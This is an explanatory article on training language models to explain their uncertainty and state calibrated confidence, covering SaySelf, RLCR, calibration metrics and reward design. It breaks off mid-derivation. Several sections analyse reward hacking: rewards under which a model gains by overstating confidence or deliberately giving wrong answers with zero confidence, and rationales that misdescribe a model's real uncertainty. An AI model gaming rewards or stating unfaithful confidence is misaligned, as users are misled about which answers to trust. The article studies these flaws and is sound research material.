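# Training language models to explain their uncertainty before stating a confidence

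## What does it mean for a model to explain its uncertainty?

A large language model's false answers read as fluently as its true ones, so researchers look for ways to show readers which answers to trust. Usually the model adds a hedging word or a percentage. Some researchers also train models to write an *uncertainty rationale*, a short explanation of what the model is unsure about and why. The model then writes a *stated confidence*, its estimate of the probability that its answer is correct.

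Two training methods recur in this work. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SaySelf*, trained a model on summaries of how its own answers disagree, then trained it further to adjust its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR, which rewards a model for both correct answers and calibrated confidence. Both teams ran their main experiments on models of about 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

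One of the questions in the SaySelf paper asks when the town that houses the Howard Centre became a garden city. A model could respond in any of these ways (the wording and the number are invented, the doubts are those in the paper):

- "1903."
- "1903. Confidence: 0.6."
- "1903. I am not sure which town the Howard Centre is in. It is probably Letchworth, which dates from 1903, but it could be Welwyn Garden City, which dates from 1920. Confidence: 0.6."

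The Howard Centre is in Welwyn Garden City, so all three responses are wrong. A reader who sees only the date has no warning of this, and one who also sees the confidence number knows the answer may be wrong but not where the mistake might be. With the rationale, the reader knows to look up the town and can find the error. Rationales are useful in this way only if the doubt they express is one the model really has.

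### Where the doubts come from

A model asked the same question a hundred times will often give several different answers. The software draws each token at random, using probabilities the model computes, and an early difference, such as Letchworth instead of Welwyn, affects the rest of the response. The *answer distribution* is the set of answers with their frequencies. For the Howard Centre it might be 1903 in 60 responses, 1920 in 35 and 1841 in 5. These counts are made up, but Xu and colleagues did find all three dates when they sampled this question 100 times.

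The distribution of answers depends on the sampling settings. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, which makes the answers more varied. Xu and colleagues used a fairly high temperature of 1.2 to build their training data. Someone also has to decide which strings count as the same answer, since "1903" and "It was founded in 1903" differ only in wording.

*SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) uses what a model "believes" as shorthand for the distribution of answers the model could give if sampled many times. Other definitions exist, and the choice can change the conclusion. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared three estimators of internal confidence on identical reasoning texts and reached different verdicts on how honestly the same model expressed its confidence. There may be no single internal quantity for a rationale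 to describe.

Two kinds of training shape what a model writes about its uncertainty. *Supervised fine-tuning* adjusts the model's parameters so that it reproduces example responses, including their rationales. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own responses, a program scores each one, and the parameters shift towards responses that scored well. The common form, *correctness-only reinforcement learning* (RLVR), scores only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. SaySelf and RLCR also score the stated confidence, but neither directly scores the content of the rationale. A rationale can therefore stop matching the model's actual uncertainty without lowering the reward, as long as the answer and stated confidence still score well.

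### Three claims that need separate evidence

A trained model can write a plausible doubt followed by a plausible confidence without having any of the following three properties. Its confidence may be *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 0.6 confidence are right about 60% of the time. Its rationale may be *faithful*, meaning that it describes the model's actual answer distribution. And its confidence may *depend on* the rationale, meaning that a different rationale would have led to a different number.

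Each can hold alone. Imagine three models that all get 60% of a large set of questions right:

| Model | What it writes after each answer | Calibrated | Faithful | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "I am unsure of the exact date", whatever the question, then 0.6 | yes | no | no |
| B | An accurate account of its competing answers, then 0.95 every time | no | yes | no |
| C | Doubts that never appear in its samples, then 0.3 if it listed any and 1.0 if it listed none | no | no | yes |

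If Model C's invented doubts are unrelated to whether it is right, then 60% of its answers are correct at stated confidences of both 0.3 and 1.0. Yet deleting the doubts from its text would make its stated confidence jump.

Calibration depends on whether a model's answers are correct, so someone has to check them against the facts. It is a property of a set of answers, because a single answer can't be correct 60% of the time.

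A summary of a model's uncertainty is faithful if it reflects the answers the model would give, whether or not they are correct. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a model whose sampled answers to a question about France's main city are mostly Paris, with some Marseille and Toulouse. A summary that mentions only Paris is unfaithful because it omits the other two cities. A summary that adds that Orléans was once the capital is also unfaithful, even if that is true, because Orléans is not among the sampled answers. Formally, they require the summary to be exactly as useful as the samples for predicting the model's next answer: p(B | S) = p(B | A), where A is the set of sampled answers, S is the summary and B is a further answer.

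A model can therefore be faithful and wrong. If all hundred samples give 1903, "I have no doubt about this" describes the model accurately even when its answer about Hertfordshire is wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such cases "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them. They regard faithfulness as the more reachable goal because it requires a model to report its own state, which in principle is available to it, but not to know when that state matches the truth.

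Some research uses a narrower notion of faithfulness. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) rates how decisive each sentence would sound to a human reader, from 0 to 1. The score is one minus the average absolute difference between this rating and the model's internal confidence in the sentence. It penalizes a model that sounds sure while its samples disagree, but would not penalize one that hedges by the right amount about the wrong thing, such as the date when its samples disagree about the town.

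The claim that a model's confidence depends on its rationale is causal, and the order of the text only partly settles it. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a confidence written before any reasoning can reflect only the question, while one written afterwards can also reflect the particular answer. Similarly, a confidence written after a rationale can draw on that rationale, but it may not. Testing whether it does requires an experiment that holds the question and answer fixed, changes the rationale and checks whether the confidence changes.

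A model's stated confidence may not depend on the rationale written before it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, as it rated its own answers. They found a signal of confidence at the line break immediately after the answer, before the model had to write its rating. When they replaced the activity there with activity from a question on which the model had been unsure, the rating fell, even though the text of the question and answer was unchanged. So information that the model uses for its rating can be present before a rationale begins. This evidence applies to SaySelf and RLCR only in a limited way, for two reasons. In the main experiments, Kumaran and colleagues told the model to output only a rating, so there was no rationale between the answer and the number. Also, when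 they scrambled the answer and then restored the signal, only part of the original confidence returned, so the rating may also depend on information that reaches it by other routes.

When Damani and colleagues told their RLCR model to skip its written analysis of uncertainty, it kept most of its calibration advantage over a model trained for correctness alone. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that the written analysis is faithful. Xu and colleagues come close to treating calibration and faithfulness as the same thing. In their limitations section, they concede that unfaithful reasoning could produce unfaithful rationales, but answer that the rationales "substantially enhance calibration performance". Even if they do, that doesn't show the rationales are faithful. Yona and colleagues describe how a gap between the two could arise. A model might learn a rule such as hedging whenever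 a question names something rare, and so sound as if it knows its own uncertainty without consulting its internal state.

### Measuring the number

Ten answers are enough to compute the three measures of stated confidence that appear throughout this research. Suppose a model states 0.9 confidence on five answers and gets four right, then states 0.3 on another five and gets two right. Its accuracy is 60%.

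*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. It then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. A lower ECE is better. For example, if the answers fall into two groups, with accuracy of 0.8 at confidence 0.9 and 0.4 at confidence 0.3, both gaps are 0.1 and the ECE is 0.10.

The *Brier score* averages the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) over all answers, without grouping them. Lower is again better. At 0.9, the four correct answers contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one contributes 0.81. At 0.3, the two correct answers contribute 0.49 each and the three wrong ones 0.09 each. The total over the ten answers is 2.10, so the Brier score is 0.21.

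*AUROC* is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them and ties in 10, which gives 17/24, or 0.71. Random confidences would give 0.5 on average.

Yona and colleagues point out that a model that says 0.6 every time and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence tells the reader nothing about which answers to check. This problem shows up in AUROC but not in ECE, so reporting ECE alone is not enough. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%.

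### The trouble with SaySelf's "ECE"

Xu and colleagues report large reductions in ECE, but the formula printed in their paper averages the absolute difference between confidence and correctness over all answers, without grouping them as ECE does. This changes which behaviour gets the best score.

Take the ten answers again, and compare the model above with two that state the same confidence every time:

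| Stated confidence (accuracy 60%) | ECE with groups | Gap per answer | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five answers, 0.3 on five | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Always 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Always 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Two models each answer ten questions and get six right. The first always gives a confidence of 0.6, so it misses by 0.4 on each correct answer and by 0.6 on each wrong one, an average of 0.48. The second always gives a confidence of 1, so it misses by 0 on each correct answer and by 1 on each wrong one, an average of 0.40. The overconfident model therefore has a smaller average error than the calibrated one. The Brier score ranks them correctly because it squares each miss before averaging, which gives the calibrated model 0.24 and the overconfident model 0.40, where lower is better.

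The same problem arises beyond this example. For a model with accuracy p that always states confidence c, the expected gap per answer is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + c(1 − 2p). This is linear in c, so it is lowest at c = 1 if the model is right more than half the time and at c = 0 if it is right less than half the time. The model therefore scores best by rounding every confidence to 0 or 1. The expected Brier score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest exactly at c = p, as *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also proves. A measure that gives the best expected score when the stated confidence equals the true accuracy is called a *proper scoring rule*. SaySelf's training reward is a quadratic of this kind, so the flaw is in the measure it reports, not in its training objective.

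If the printed formula produced the reported errors, a model could nearly match or beat SaySelf's error by stating the same confidence on every answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, SaySelf has an accuracy of 0.3585 and an error of 0.3558. A model with the same accuracy that always stated zero confidence would have an error of 0.3585. On HaluEval, a test of factual errors, SaySelf has an accuracy of 0.8425 and an error of 0.2661, the best among the methods compared. Always stating full confidence at that accuracy would give an error of 0.1575. SaySelf's confidences may still be informative, and the AUROC figures that Xu and colleagues also report do not share this problem, but the per-answer errors cannot establish calibration.

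The team may have computed the standard ECE and misprinted the formula. They cite the 2017 work by Chuan Guo and colleagues on neural-network calibration, which does group predictions. In the README released with their code, Xu, Wu and colleagues attribute the result tables to a script called evaluate.py, but they don't say whether it groups the answers. Only checking the script would settle the question. Until someone does, it is sensible to assume they used the printed formula and not to compare SaySelf's figures with anyone else's ECE.

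Li and colleagues retrained SaySelf on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and scored it with a proper ten-bin expected calibration error (ECE). Averaged over five datasets, the error fell from 0.277 to 0.249 on Llama, from 0.378 to 0.341 on Qwen and from 0.439 to 0.406 on Ministral. These improvements are small, and on Llama the error rose on two of the five datasets. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and the prompts they print ask for a short answer and a confidence with no rationale in between, so they did not test SaySelf as its designers intended.

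## How are the explanations made and taught?

People can write example responses for most fine-tuning tasks, but nobody knows offhand what Mistral 7B, a small open model, is unsure about. Xu and colleagues therefore sampled the model's answers many times and used GPT-4, a much stronger model, to describe the disagreements among them.

Earlier training data had less detail. Xu and colleagues compare their work with R-Tuning, a 2023 method that added "I am sure" to correct responses and "I am unsure" to incorrect ones. They also discuss a 2022 method by Lin and colleagues, which gave all questions of one type the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy on that type. A model trained with either method can signal doubt but doesn't learn to describe it.

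### From a hundred answers to one training example

Xu and colleagues started with 90,000 questions from HotpotQA. Mistral 7B answered each one 100 times at a temperature of 1.2, writing out its reasoning each time.

Many of those responses were nearly identical. The team compared them using Instructor, a model that converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they clustered responses that met a similarity threshold of 0.9 and recorded the size of each cluster. They then kept one randomly chosen response per cluster.

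Picking a response at random is safe only if the responses in a cluster agree. Xu and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.94 within clusters, but a threshold of 0.9 would almost automatically produce a figure like that. They also read three clusters by hand and found that 58%, 80% and 74% of the responses matched exactly, while the rest differed mainly in wording. The hand check is more convincing, but three clusters is a very small sample.

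The clustering compares whole responses, including the reasoning, not just final answers. It could therefore separate two responses that reach 1903 through different reasoning, or group two that differ only in a date. Either error would distort the confidence labels, which come from cluster sizes.

Next the team compared the response kept from each cluster with HotpotQA's reference answer. They counted a response as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it. If no response passed, they dropped the question. Otherwise the correct response became the answer for the model to imitate, and the size of its cluster determined the confidence:

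c = round(10 × S / N)

Here S is the number of responses in the correct cluster and N is 100. If 80 responses fall in that cluster, the confidence is 8. Xu and colleagues describe a scale from 1 to 10 but don't explain how they handled clusters of four or fewer responses, for which the formula gives 0.

GPT-4 wrote the rationale. Xu and colleagues gave it the question, the correct response, the incorrect responses and the percentage of samples for each response. They asked it to explain in one to three sentences why the model was uncertain, writing in the first person as if it were that model and discussing only knowledge and facts relevant to the question. They told it to return "N/A" if the incorrect responses were consistent with the correct one.

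### The "Sky High" example

The instructions to GPT-4 include a worked example, which shows what the method produces when the correct answer is rare. The question asks which actor is married to the actress who starred in *Sky High*, a 2005 film. The example lists three responses:

| Actress and husband in the response | Share of samples | Label given to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly Preston, married to John Travolta | 6% | correct |
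| Kristen Bell, married to Dax Shepard | 33% | incorrect |
| Kelly Clarkson, married to Brandon Blackstock | 17% | incorrect |

The other 44% of samples do not appear. With 6 samples out of 100 in the correct cluster, the formula gives round(0.6), so the confidence is 1. A training example built from these samples would read roughly as follows (paraphrased and shortened):

"The actress is Kelly Preston, so the answer is John Travolta. I am uncertain which actress it is. It is very probably Kristen Bell and not Kelly Preston, and it might be Kelly Clarkson. My confidence is 1."

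It is strange to teach a model to name an actress as its answer and then say that Dax Shepard is more likely. This happens because the answer comes from HotpotQA's reference data, while the doubts come from the model's own samples.

*Sky High* is an extreme case, and the oddity disappears when the largest group of answers is also the correct one. Researchers can also avoid it by labelling the most common answer, whether or not it is right. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) does this, so if the most common answer appears in 6 of 10 samples, the target confidence is 0.6. For open-ended questions, GPT-4.1 groups the answers by meaning, so differences in reasoning don't split a group. In the *Sky High* example, the largest group shown is Kristen Bell's husband, which would get a confidence of 0.33 under this rule.

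The wording of the example rationale also loses information. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4 to include the percentages, but their example describes 33% as "a high probability" and 17% as "some probability" instead. The trained model's rationale for the Howard Centre question is similarly vague, with "a strong possibility" for Letchworth and "some belief" for Cambridge. A reader can tell which alternatives the model is considering but not how often each would appear.

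### What the model learns to write

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to maximise this sum over all training examples:

log P(s | q) + log P(r | s, q) + log P(c′ | s, r, q)

In this formula, q is the question, s is the answer with its reasoning, r is the rationale, and c′ is the sentence that states the confidence. The three terms add up to log P(s, r, c′ | q), the log probability of the whole response given the question, so the training is ordinary next-word prediction on one continuous text. The objective rewards the model for matching GPT-4's words, and no term compares a rationale with the samples it is based on.

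The order of the text matters too. The model writes its answer first, so the rationale can't change it, and its confidence last.

After training, the model produces all three parts in one pass. On the Howard Centre question, it writes an answer based on Letchworth and then adds that the town could be Welwyn Garden City, without having generated a second answer. It has learned from other questions what kinds of disagreement to expect, and it uses this to predict what further samples would contain. The prediction can be wrong, and nothing checks it at this stage.

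The alternative is to sample every time someone asks a question. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the SelfReflect paper, timed this on four reasoning models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. On average, a direct answer took 1.96 seconds, a one-pass summary of the possible answers took 3.60 seconds, and sampling 20 answers and then summarising them took 8.57 seconds.

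Even when the model writes its rationale in one pass, it has to generate more text. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model trained by Damani and colleagues averaged 249 tokens with its uncertainty analysis and 113 without it.

*CLAIM* (2026) applies the same idea to clarifying questions. The training data come from repeated exchanges between several models, and fine-tuning then teaches the behaviour to a single model. If a question is ambiguous, that model asks the user about one aspect of its meaning; otherwise it answers.

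### What the data leave out

Every answer in SaySelf's supervised data was judged correct by a text-matching check. Xu and colleagues removed the other questions to avoid training the model on false statements. As a result, the data contain no examples of total ignorance, in which all hundred attempts fail, and no wrong answers followed by a low confidence. After its own mistakes, the model therefore has to extrapolate from examples with correct answers.

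Xu and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that supervised fine-tuning tends to produce similar confidence levels for all responses, too low for correct ones and too high for incorrect ones. They therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model's reward also depends on the confidence it gives to wrong answers.

Some of the problem may remain after that second stage. On SQuADRUN, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the finished model's average confidence was 0.74 on answerable questions and 0.50 on unanswerable ones. That gap was larger than for any competing method, so the model does distinguish the two kinds of question to some extent, but 0.50 is still high for questions that have no answer.

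SaySelf's label is roughly the share of attempts in which the original model solved the question. The trained model writes it after a specific answer, so a reader will take it as the chance that this answer is right. *CALIBER* distinguishes these two quantities.

In the *Sky High* example, 6% is a fair estimate of the chance that a new attempt will succeed, but not of the chance that "John Travolta" is correct, since the reference answer already confirms it. A calibration test on SaySelf's supervised data would find 100% accuracy at every confidence level. The labels make more sense as a description of how the original model behaved than as estimates of the chance that the accompanying answers are right.

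The labels describe Mistral 7B before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes its answers. A model trained to answer "John Travolta" will probably give that answer more than 6% of the time, so the confidence of 1 it was taught will be too low.

The change seems substantial, judging by the accuracy figures from Xu and colleagues. The original model answered 15.6% of HotpotQA test questions correctly when prompted directly, and 37.1% after the supervised stage alone. Not all of the gain is new knowledge, since a baseline that sampled the original model repeatedly already reached 32.9%. But the answer distribution has clearly changed, and the labels have not been updated to match.

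*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) uses a similar label but reduces both this problem and that of missing wrong answers. The target is again the share of sampled answers that are correct, rounded to a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Because the scale includes 0, a question the model never solves can stay in the data. The training applies only to the words that state the confidence, so it doesn't directly teach the model new answers or rationales.

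GPT-4 had information on which response was correct when it wrote the rationales. Xu and colleagues told it not to reveal this information, because the trained model would not have it. Hiding the information may not be enough, because having it also affects which explanation seems natural.

The *Sky High* rationale, for example, includes a sentence in which the speaker admits to confusing an actress's voice roles with her on-screen appearances. The sampled response about Kristen Bell does mention a voice role, but it shows no sign of confusion. Only someone who already believed that Bell was the wrong answer would diagnose this mistake. A model trained on such sentences learns to produce diagnoses without the information needed to make them.

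GPT-4 was not allowed to use phrases such as "my responses", because the trained model would have only one response available when it wrote a rationale. The ban prevents a false reference to several responses, but it also means that the rationale states a belief without the count behind it. Anyone with the model could test the claim that "33 of 100 samples named Kristen Bell", but "There is a high probability that the actress is Kristen Bell" doesn't show where the probability comes from.

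The ban also seems not to have fully worked. In another of the paper's cases, the question is about the founders of Zuffa, the company that bought the Ultimate Fighting Championship. The trained model's rationale describes one candidate as appearing "in a response with lower confidence", although the model had no other response to refer to. Most likely some of GPT-4's summaries broke the ban and the model learned to do the same.

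### Other sources of doubt

SaySelf finds doubts by looking for disagreement. Other teams have used fact-checking, word probabilities or a stronger model's opinion, and the meaning of a trained model's "I am not sure" depends on the method used. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train models to express doubt within long answers such as biographies. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) presents UNITref, a method that adds a list of doubtful claims after an answer. One version of RLCR, by Damani and colleagues, uses analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

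| Training data from | Why a claim counts as doubtful | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The model's samples disagree | GPT-4 |
| Yang and colleagues | The claim fails a fact-check | GPT-4o, using ten set patterns |
| Wu and colleagues | The model gives competing wordings high probability | Fixed templates |
| Damani and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 sees a possible problem in the solution | DeepSeek-R1 |

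#### Fact-checking

Models usually express little uncertainty in long answers to begin with. In *UNCLE* (2025), a benchmark of uncertainty in long and short answers, models of every size tested expressed uncertainty only about 1% of the time in long answers.

Yang and colleagues add statements of doubt by editing the model's own text. GPT-4o splits a response into single claims and checks each against passages from sources such as Wikipedia. It then rewrites some of the false claims to express uncertainty. For example, it replaces a wrong date of birth with "I am not sure when [a person] was born." Finally, it joins the claims into a readable answer.

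To avoid an answer full of hedges, the team sets a target share α for hedged claims. If a response has T true claims and F false ones, they rewrite some of the false claims as hedged ones and drop the rest. The number they rewrite is the smaller of F and αT/(1 − α). For example, with eight true claims, four false ones and an α of 0.2, the formula gives 0.2 × 8 / 0.8 = 2, so the new answer has eight true claims and two hedged ones.

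The model is first trained to imitate these edited answers, then trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. For this second stage, Yang and colleagues also create deliberately bad edits that hedge true claims and leave false ones unchanged. DPO trains the model to favour the good edit over the original response, and the original over the bad edit.

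The negative examples seem to matter. Yang and colleagues measured the share of hedges in Mistral 7B's biographies that concerned facts the model got wrong when asked directly. Prompting the model to express doubt gave 76.6% and imitation training gave 77.1%, so imitation apparently made little difference to which facts the model hedged. Adding DPO raised the share to 80.7%.

The model's factual accuracy also rose, from 38.8% to 65.4%, but this measure ignores hedged claims, so a model can improve on it without learning any facts. The average number of false claims fell from 27.9 to 6.5. These figures suggest that the number of true claims also fell, from about 18 to about 12, though this estimate depends on how the team averaged the scores.

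Fact-checking can also find errors when the model's answers agree. If the model gives the same false date a hundred times, Yang and colleagues can mark it as doubtful, whereas Xu and colleagues would drop the question. The hedge would help a reader, but it wouldn't be faithful to the model's own uncertainty.

#### Word probabilities

Wu and colleagues start from existing human-written answers, because companies and researchers often want to fine-tune a model on such data anyway. They leave each answer unchanged and add a reflection section to the end about the claims that are unfamiliar to the model.

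To find those claims, they use a measure called claim-conditioned probability. The model reads the human answer, and at each word (strictly, each token) the software records the most likely alternatives. A second model sorts them by meaning. The score for a token is

(probability of alternatives with the same meaning) / (probability of alternatives that make the same type of claim)

The uncertainty of a claim is one minus the product of these scores over its tokens. Suppose an answer gives the population of Paris as 2 million. At the number, the model assigns 0.6 to "2" and equivalent wordings and 0.4 to other numbers. The score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6. If every other token in the claim scores 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.4. (These probabilities are invented.)

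Wu and colleagues classify a claim as uncertain if it scores above the 75th percentile of their training data. The text of the reflection then depends on how many uncertain claims the answer contains:

- If there are none, it says that the model is confident in the information.
- If there are one to ten, it lists them.
- If there are more than ten, it says that the model is unconfident about most of the answer.

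A percentile cut-off is convenient, but it marks about a quarter of the claims as uncertain whether the model knows the subject well or hardly at all. The paper describes the threshold as a heuristic and notes that its scores provide only relative measures of uncertainty. The reflections also give no reasons and no numerical confidence, so they are less informative than SaySelf's rationales.

Wu and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B learned to flag the right claims. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of uncertain claims that the model flagged and the share of other claims that it left alone, so chance is 50%. Across the training mixtures, the models scored between 57% and 72% at flagging claims they were uncertain about, but only 50% to 55% at flagging false claims.

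Better training alone would not close that gap. Even when the team used the measured uncertainty scores directly, with the best cut-off, balanced accuracy for false claims rarely exceeded 65%. A reader who checks only the flagged claims will therefore miss many errors.

#### A stronger model's opinion

For factual questions, Damani and colleagues instructed their 7-billion-parameter model to write an analysis of its uncertainty after its answer and before its confidence. The instructions asked it to be specific, avoid generic statements and mention other approaches that might lead to different answers. The model learned the rest through reinforcement learning, without any example rationales.

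This worked less well for mathematics. Rewards rose during training, but the team found that the analyses stayed generic and were often unrelated to particular steps in the solution.

Damani and colleagues added a short supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning. The small model, still untrained, solved 500 problems, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote an analysis of each solution. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to check the steps in order and mention anything ambiguous or uncertain, writing at least 300 characters in the first person, as if checking its own work. They did not ask it for a confidence. The small model then trained on its own solutions with these analyses attached.

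DeepSeek-R1 received only one solution to each problem, so its analyses can't describe how the small model's answers vary. They record what a model much better at math found in that solution. The small model may learn useful habits from them, such as rechecking a calculation, but it may also learn to express doubts it can't identify on its own. The warm-up improved calibration but somewhat reduced accuracy on other subjects.

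#### The model's own critiques

A model can also write its own training text. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), a model answers a question and then critiques its answer. The researchers keep the example if the critique correctly judges the answer, even when the answer was wrong. This fills the gap left by SaySelf, because the model trains on its own mistakes alongside text that recognises them. A drawback is that the filter checks only the verdict, so it keeps lucky guesses and discards careful critiques that reach the wrong verdict.

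*CritiCal* (2025) trains a model on written critiques of the confidence it originally gave. Conventional fine-tuning, by contrast, trains the model to imitate a better confidence number, which comes from GPT-4o or from repeated sampling.

Other recent work uses supervised examples mainly to teach a format. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) first trains on 1,800 responses with a confidence after every sentence, then uses reinforcement learning on 2,000 other examples. The stated aim of the first stage is only to change how the output looks. *UNCLE* used more data, with 40,000 examples for imitation and 20,000 for DPO, to compare training on short answers, long answers written with the *LoGU* method, and a mixture of the two.

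It is hard to tell which source of doubt works best, because these projects use different models, questions and amounts of data. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) shows how to compare sources more fairly, at least for the confidence numbers. The researchers trained three copies of a model with the same sampling and filtering and changed only the confidence target. The targets came from a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity), the frequency of each group of answers, and the confidence the model already stated. The same design would work for rationales if researchers kept the answers and confidences fixed and replaced GPT-4's summaries with text from another source.

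## Which rewards make a stated confidence honest?

Reinforcement learning uses a formula to compute a reward from the stated confidence and whether the answer is correct, so, unlike supervised fine-tuning, it doesn't need confidence labels computed in advance. Some reasonable-looking formulas encourage a model to exaggerate its confidence or even to give wrong answers on purpose.

Let p be the chance that an answer is correct and c the confidence the model states. If a correct answer earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c), the expected reward is

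p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c)

A model can increase its expected reward by changing its stated confidence c, or by changing its answer, which changes the probability p that the answer is correct. So a good reward has to give the highest expected reward for any given answer when c = p, and give a higher expected reward for answers that are more likely to be correct.

### Rewards for confidence alone

The simplest scheme is a bet in which a correct answer earns c and a wrong answer loses c. The expected reward is pc − (1 − p)c = (2p − 1)c. This favours a confidence of 1 when p is above 0.5 and 0 when p is below it, as does the per-answer error printed in the SaySelf paper.

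Xu and colleagues tested this linear reward and rejected it. On HotpotQA, it produced a reported calibration error of 0.613, compared with 0.356 for their final reward. The model's accuracy was 0.372, so stating full confidence every time would give an error of 0.628, with or without grouping. The model was probably doing something close to that. But zero confidence would have earned more reward on average, since most of the answers were wrong. Training seems to have stopped well short of the best strategy, so the result is weak evidence about what the linear reward would produce with more training. On the other five datasets, the calibration errors under the two rewards differed by 0.10 or less.

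The reward that Xu and colleagues chose is

1 − 2(correct − c)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward works out as

1 − 2p(1 − p) − 2(c − p)²

As with the Brier score, the best confidence is c = p, where the last term disappears.

Under this reward, an honest model earns 1 − 2p(1 − p) on average, where p is the probability that its answer is right. This is highest at both ends of the scale: a certainly wrong answer given with confidence 0 earns 1, the same as a certainly right answer given with confidence 1. An honest answer with an even chance of being right earns only 0.5, so the model would do better to write nonsense and state a confidence of 0.

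SaySelf did not collapse in this way. During reinforcement learning, accuracy fell by about one percentage point on HotpotQA and rose on three of the other five datasets. Xu and colleagues started from a model that could already give proper answers and trained it for only about an hour, so training may have ended before the model found the loophole.

### Paying for correct answers as well

Damani and colleagues closed the loophole by adding a point for a correct answer. The RLCR reward is

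correct − (correct − c)²

A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² = 2c − c², and a wrong one earns −c². The expected reward is

p(2c − c²) − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The best confidence is again c = p, but the expected reward there is now p². This increases with p, so answers that are more likely to be correct get a higher expected reward, while deliberate nonsense with confidence 0 gets none.

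A bet shows why this works. Suppose a ticket pays 2 if the answer is correct and costs 2t, where t is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The model buys the ticket whenever its stated confidence c is above t. Averaged over all prices, a correct answer earns 2c − c² and a wrong one loses c², which is the RLCR reward. Overstating its confidence makes the model buy some tickets for more than they are worth, and understating it makes the model pass up some worth buying. Every ticket is worth more when the answer is more likely to be correct. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over thresholds for declining to answer.

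The two rewards favor different answers to the Howard Centre question. Suppose 1903 has a 60% chance of being right, 1920 has 30% and 1841 has 10%. If the model states these probabilities as its confidences, the expected RLCR rewards are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, so 1903 is the best choice. The expected SaySelf rewards are 0.52, 0.58 and 0.82, so the best choice is 1841, the least likely date.

The table compares the rewards, including two logarithmic ones discussed below. The last four columns give the expected reward when the model states the best confidence for each value of p.

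| Reward | If correct | If wrong | Best c | p = 0 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | any | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Linear | c | −c | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SaySelf | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | 1 − 2c² | p | 1 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 1 |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | p | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | ln c | ln(1 − c) | p | 0 | −0.61 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | p | 0 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 1 |

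RLCR also rewards a model for telling easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the rest. If it states 0.6 every time, it is calibrated overall and its average reward is 0.36 per question. If it states 0.9 on the easier half and 0.3 on the harder half, its average reward rises to (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45.

### RLCR's theorem and the logarithmic score

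Damani and colleagues prove two things about their reward:

- For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals that answer's chance of being correct.
- Among answers given with such honest confidences, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be correct.

The proof covers a wider family of rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns a bonus λ, and the model also receives a penalty that depends on its stated confidence c, equal to S₁(c) if the answer is correct and S₀(c) if it is wrong. The penalty must come from a proper scoring rule, so that an honest confidence gives the lowest expected penalty.

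The first part holds because the bonus doesn't depend on c. The best confidence is therefore the one with the lowest expected penalty, which is c = p.

For the second part, write down what an honest model earns:

W(p) = λp − pS₁(p) − (1 − p)S₀(p)

Better answers always pay at least as much if W never falls as p rises. Its slope is

W′(p) = λ − S₁(p) + S₀(p) − [pS₁′(p) + (1 − p)S₀′(p)]

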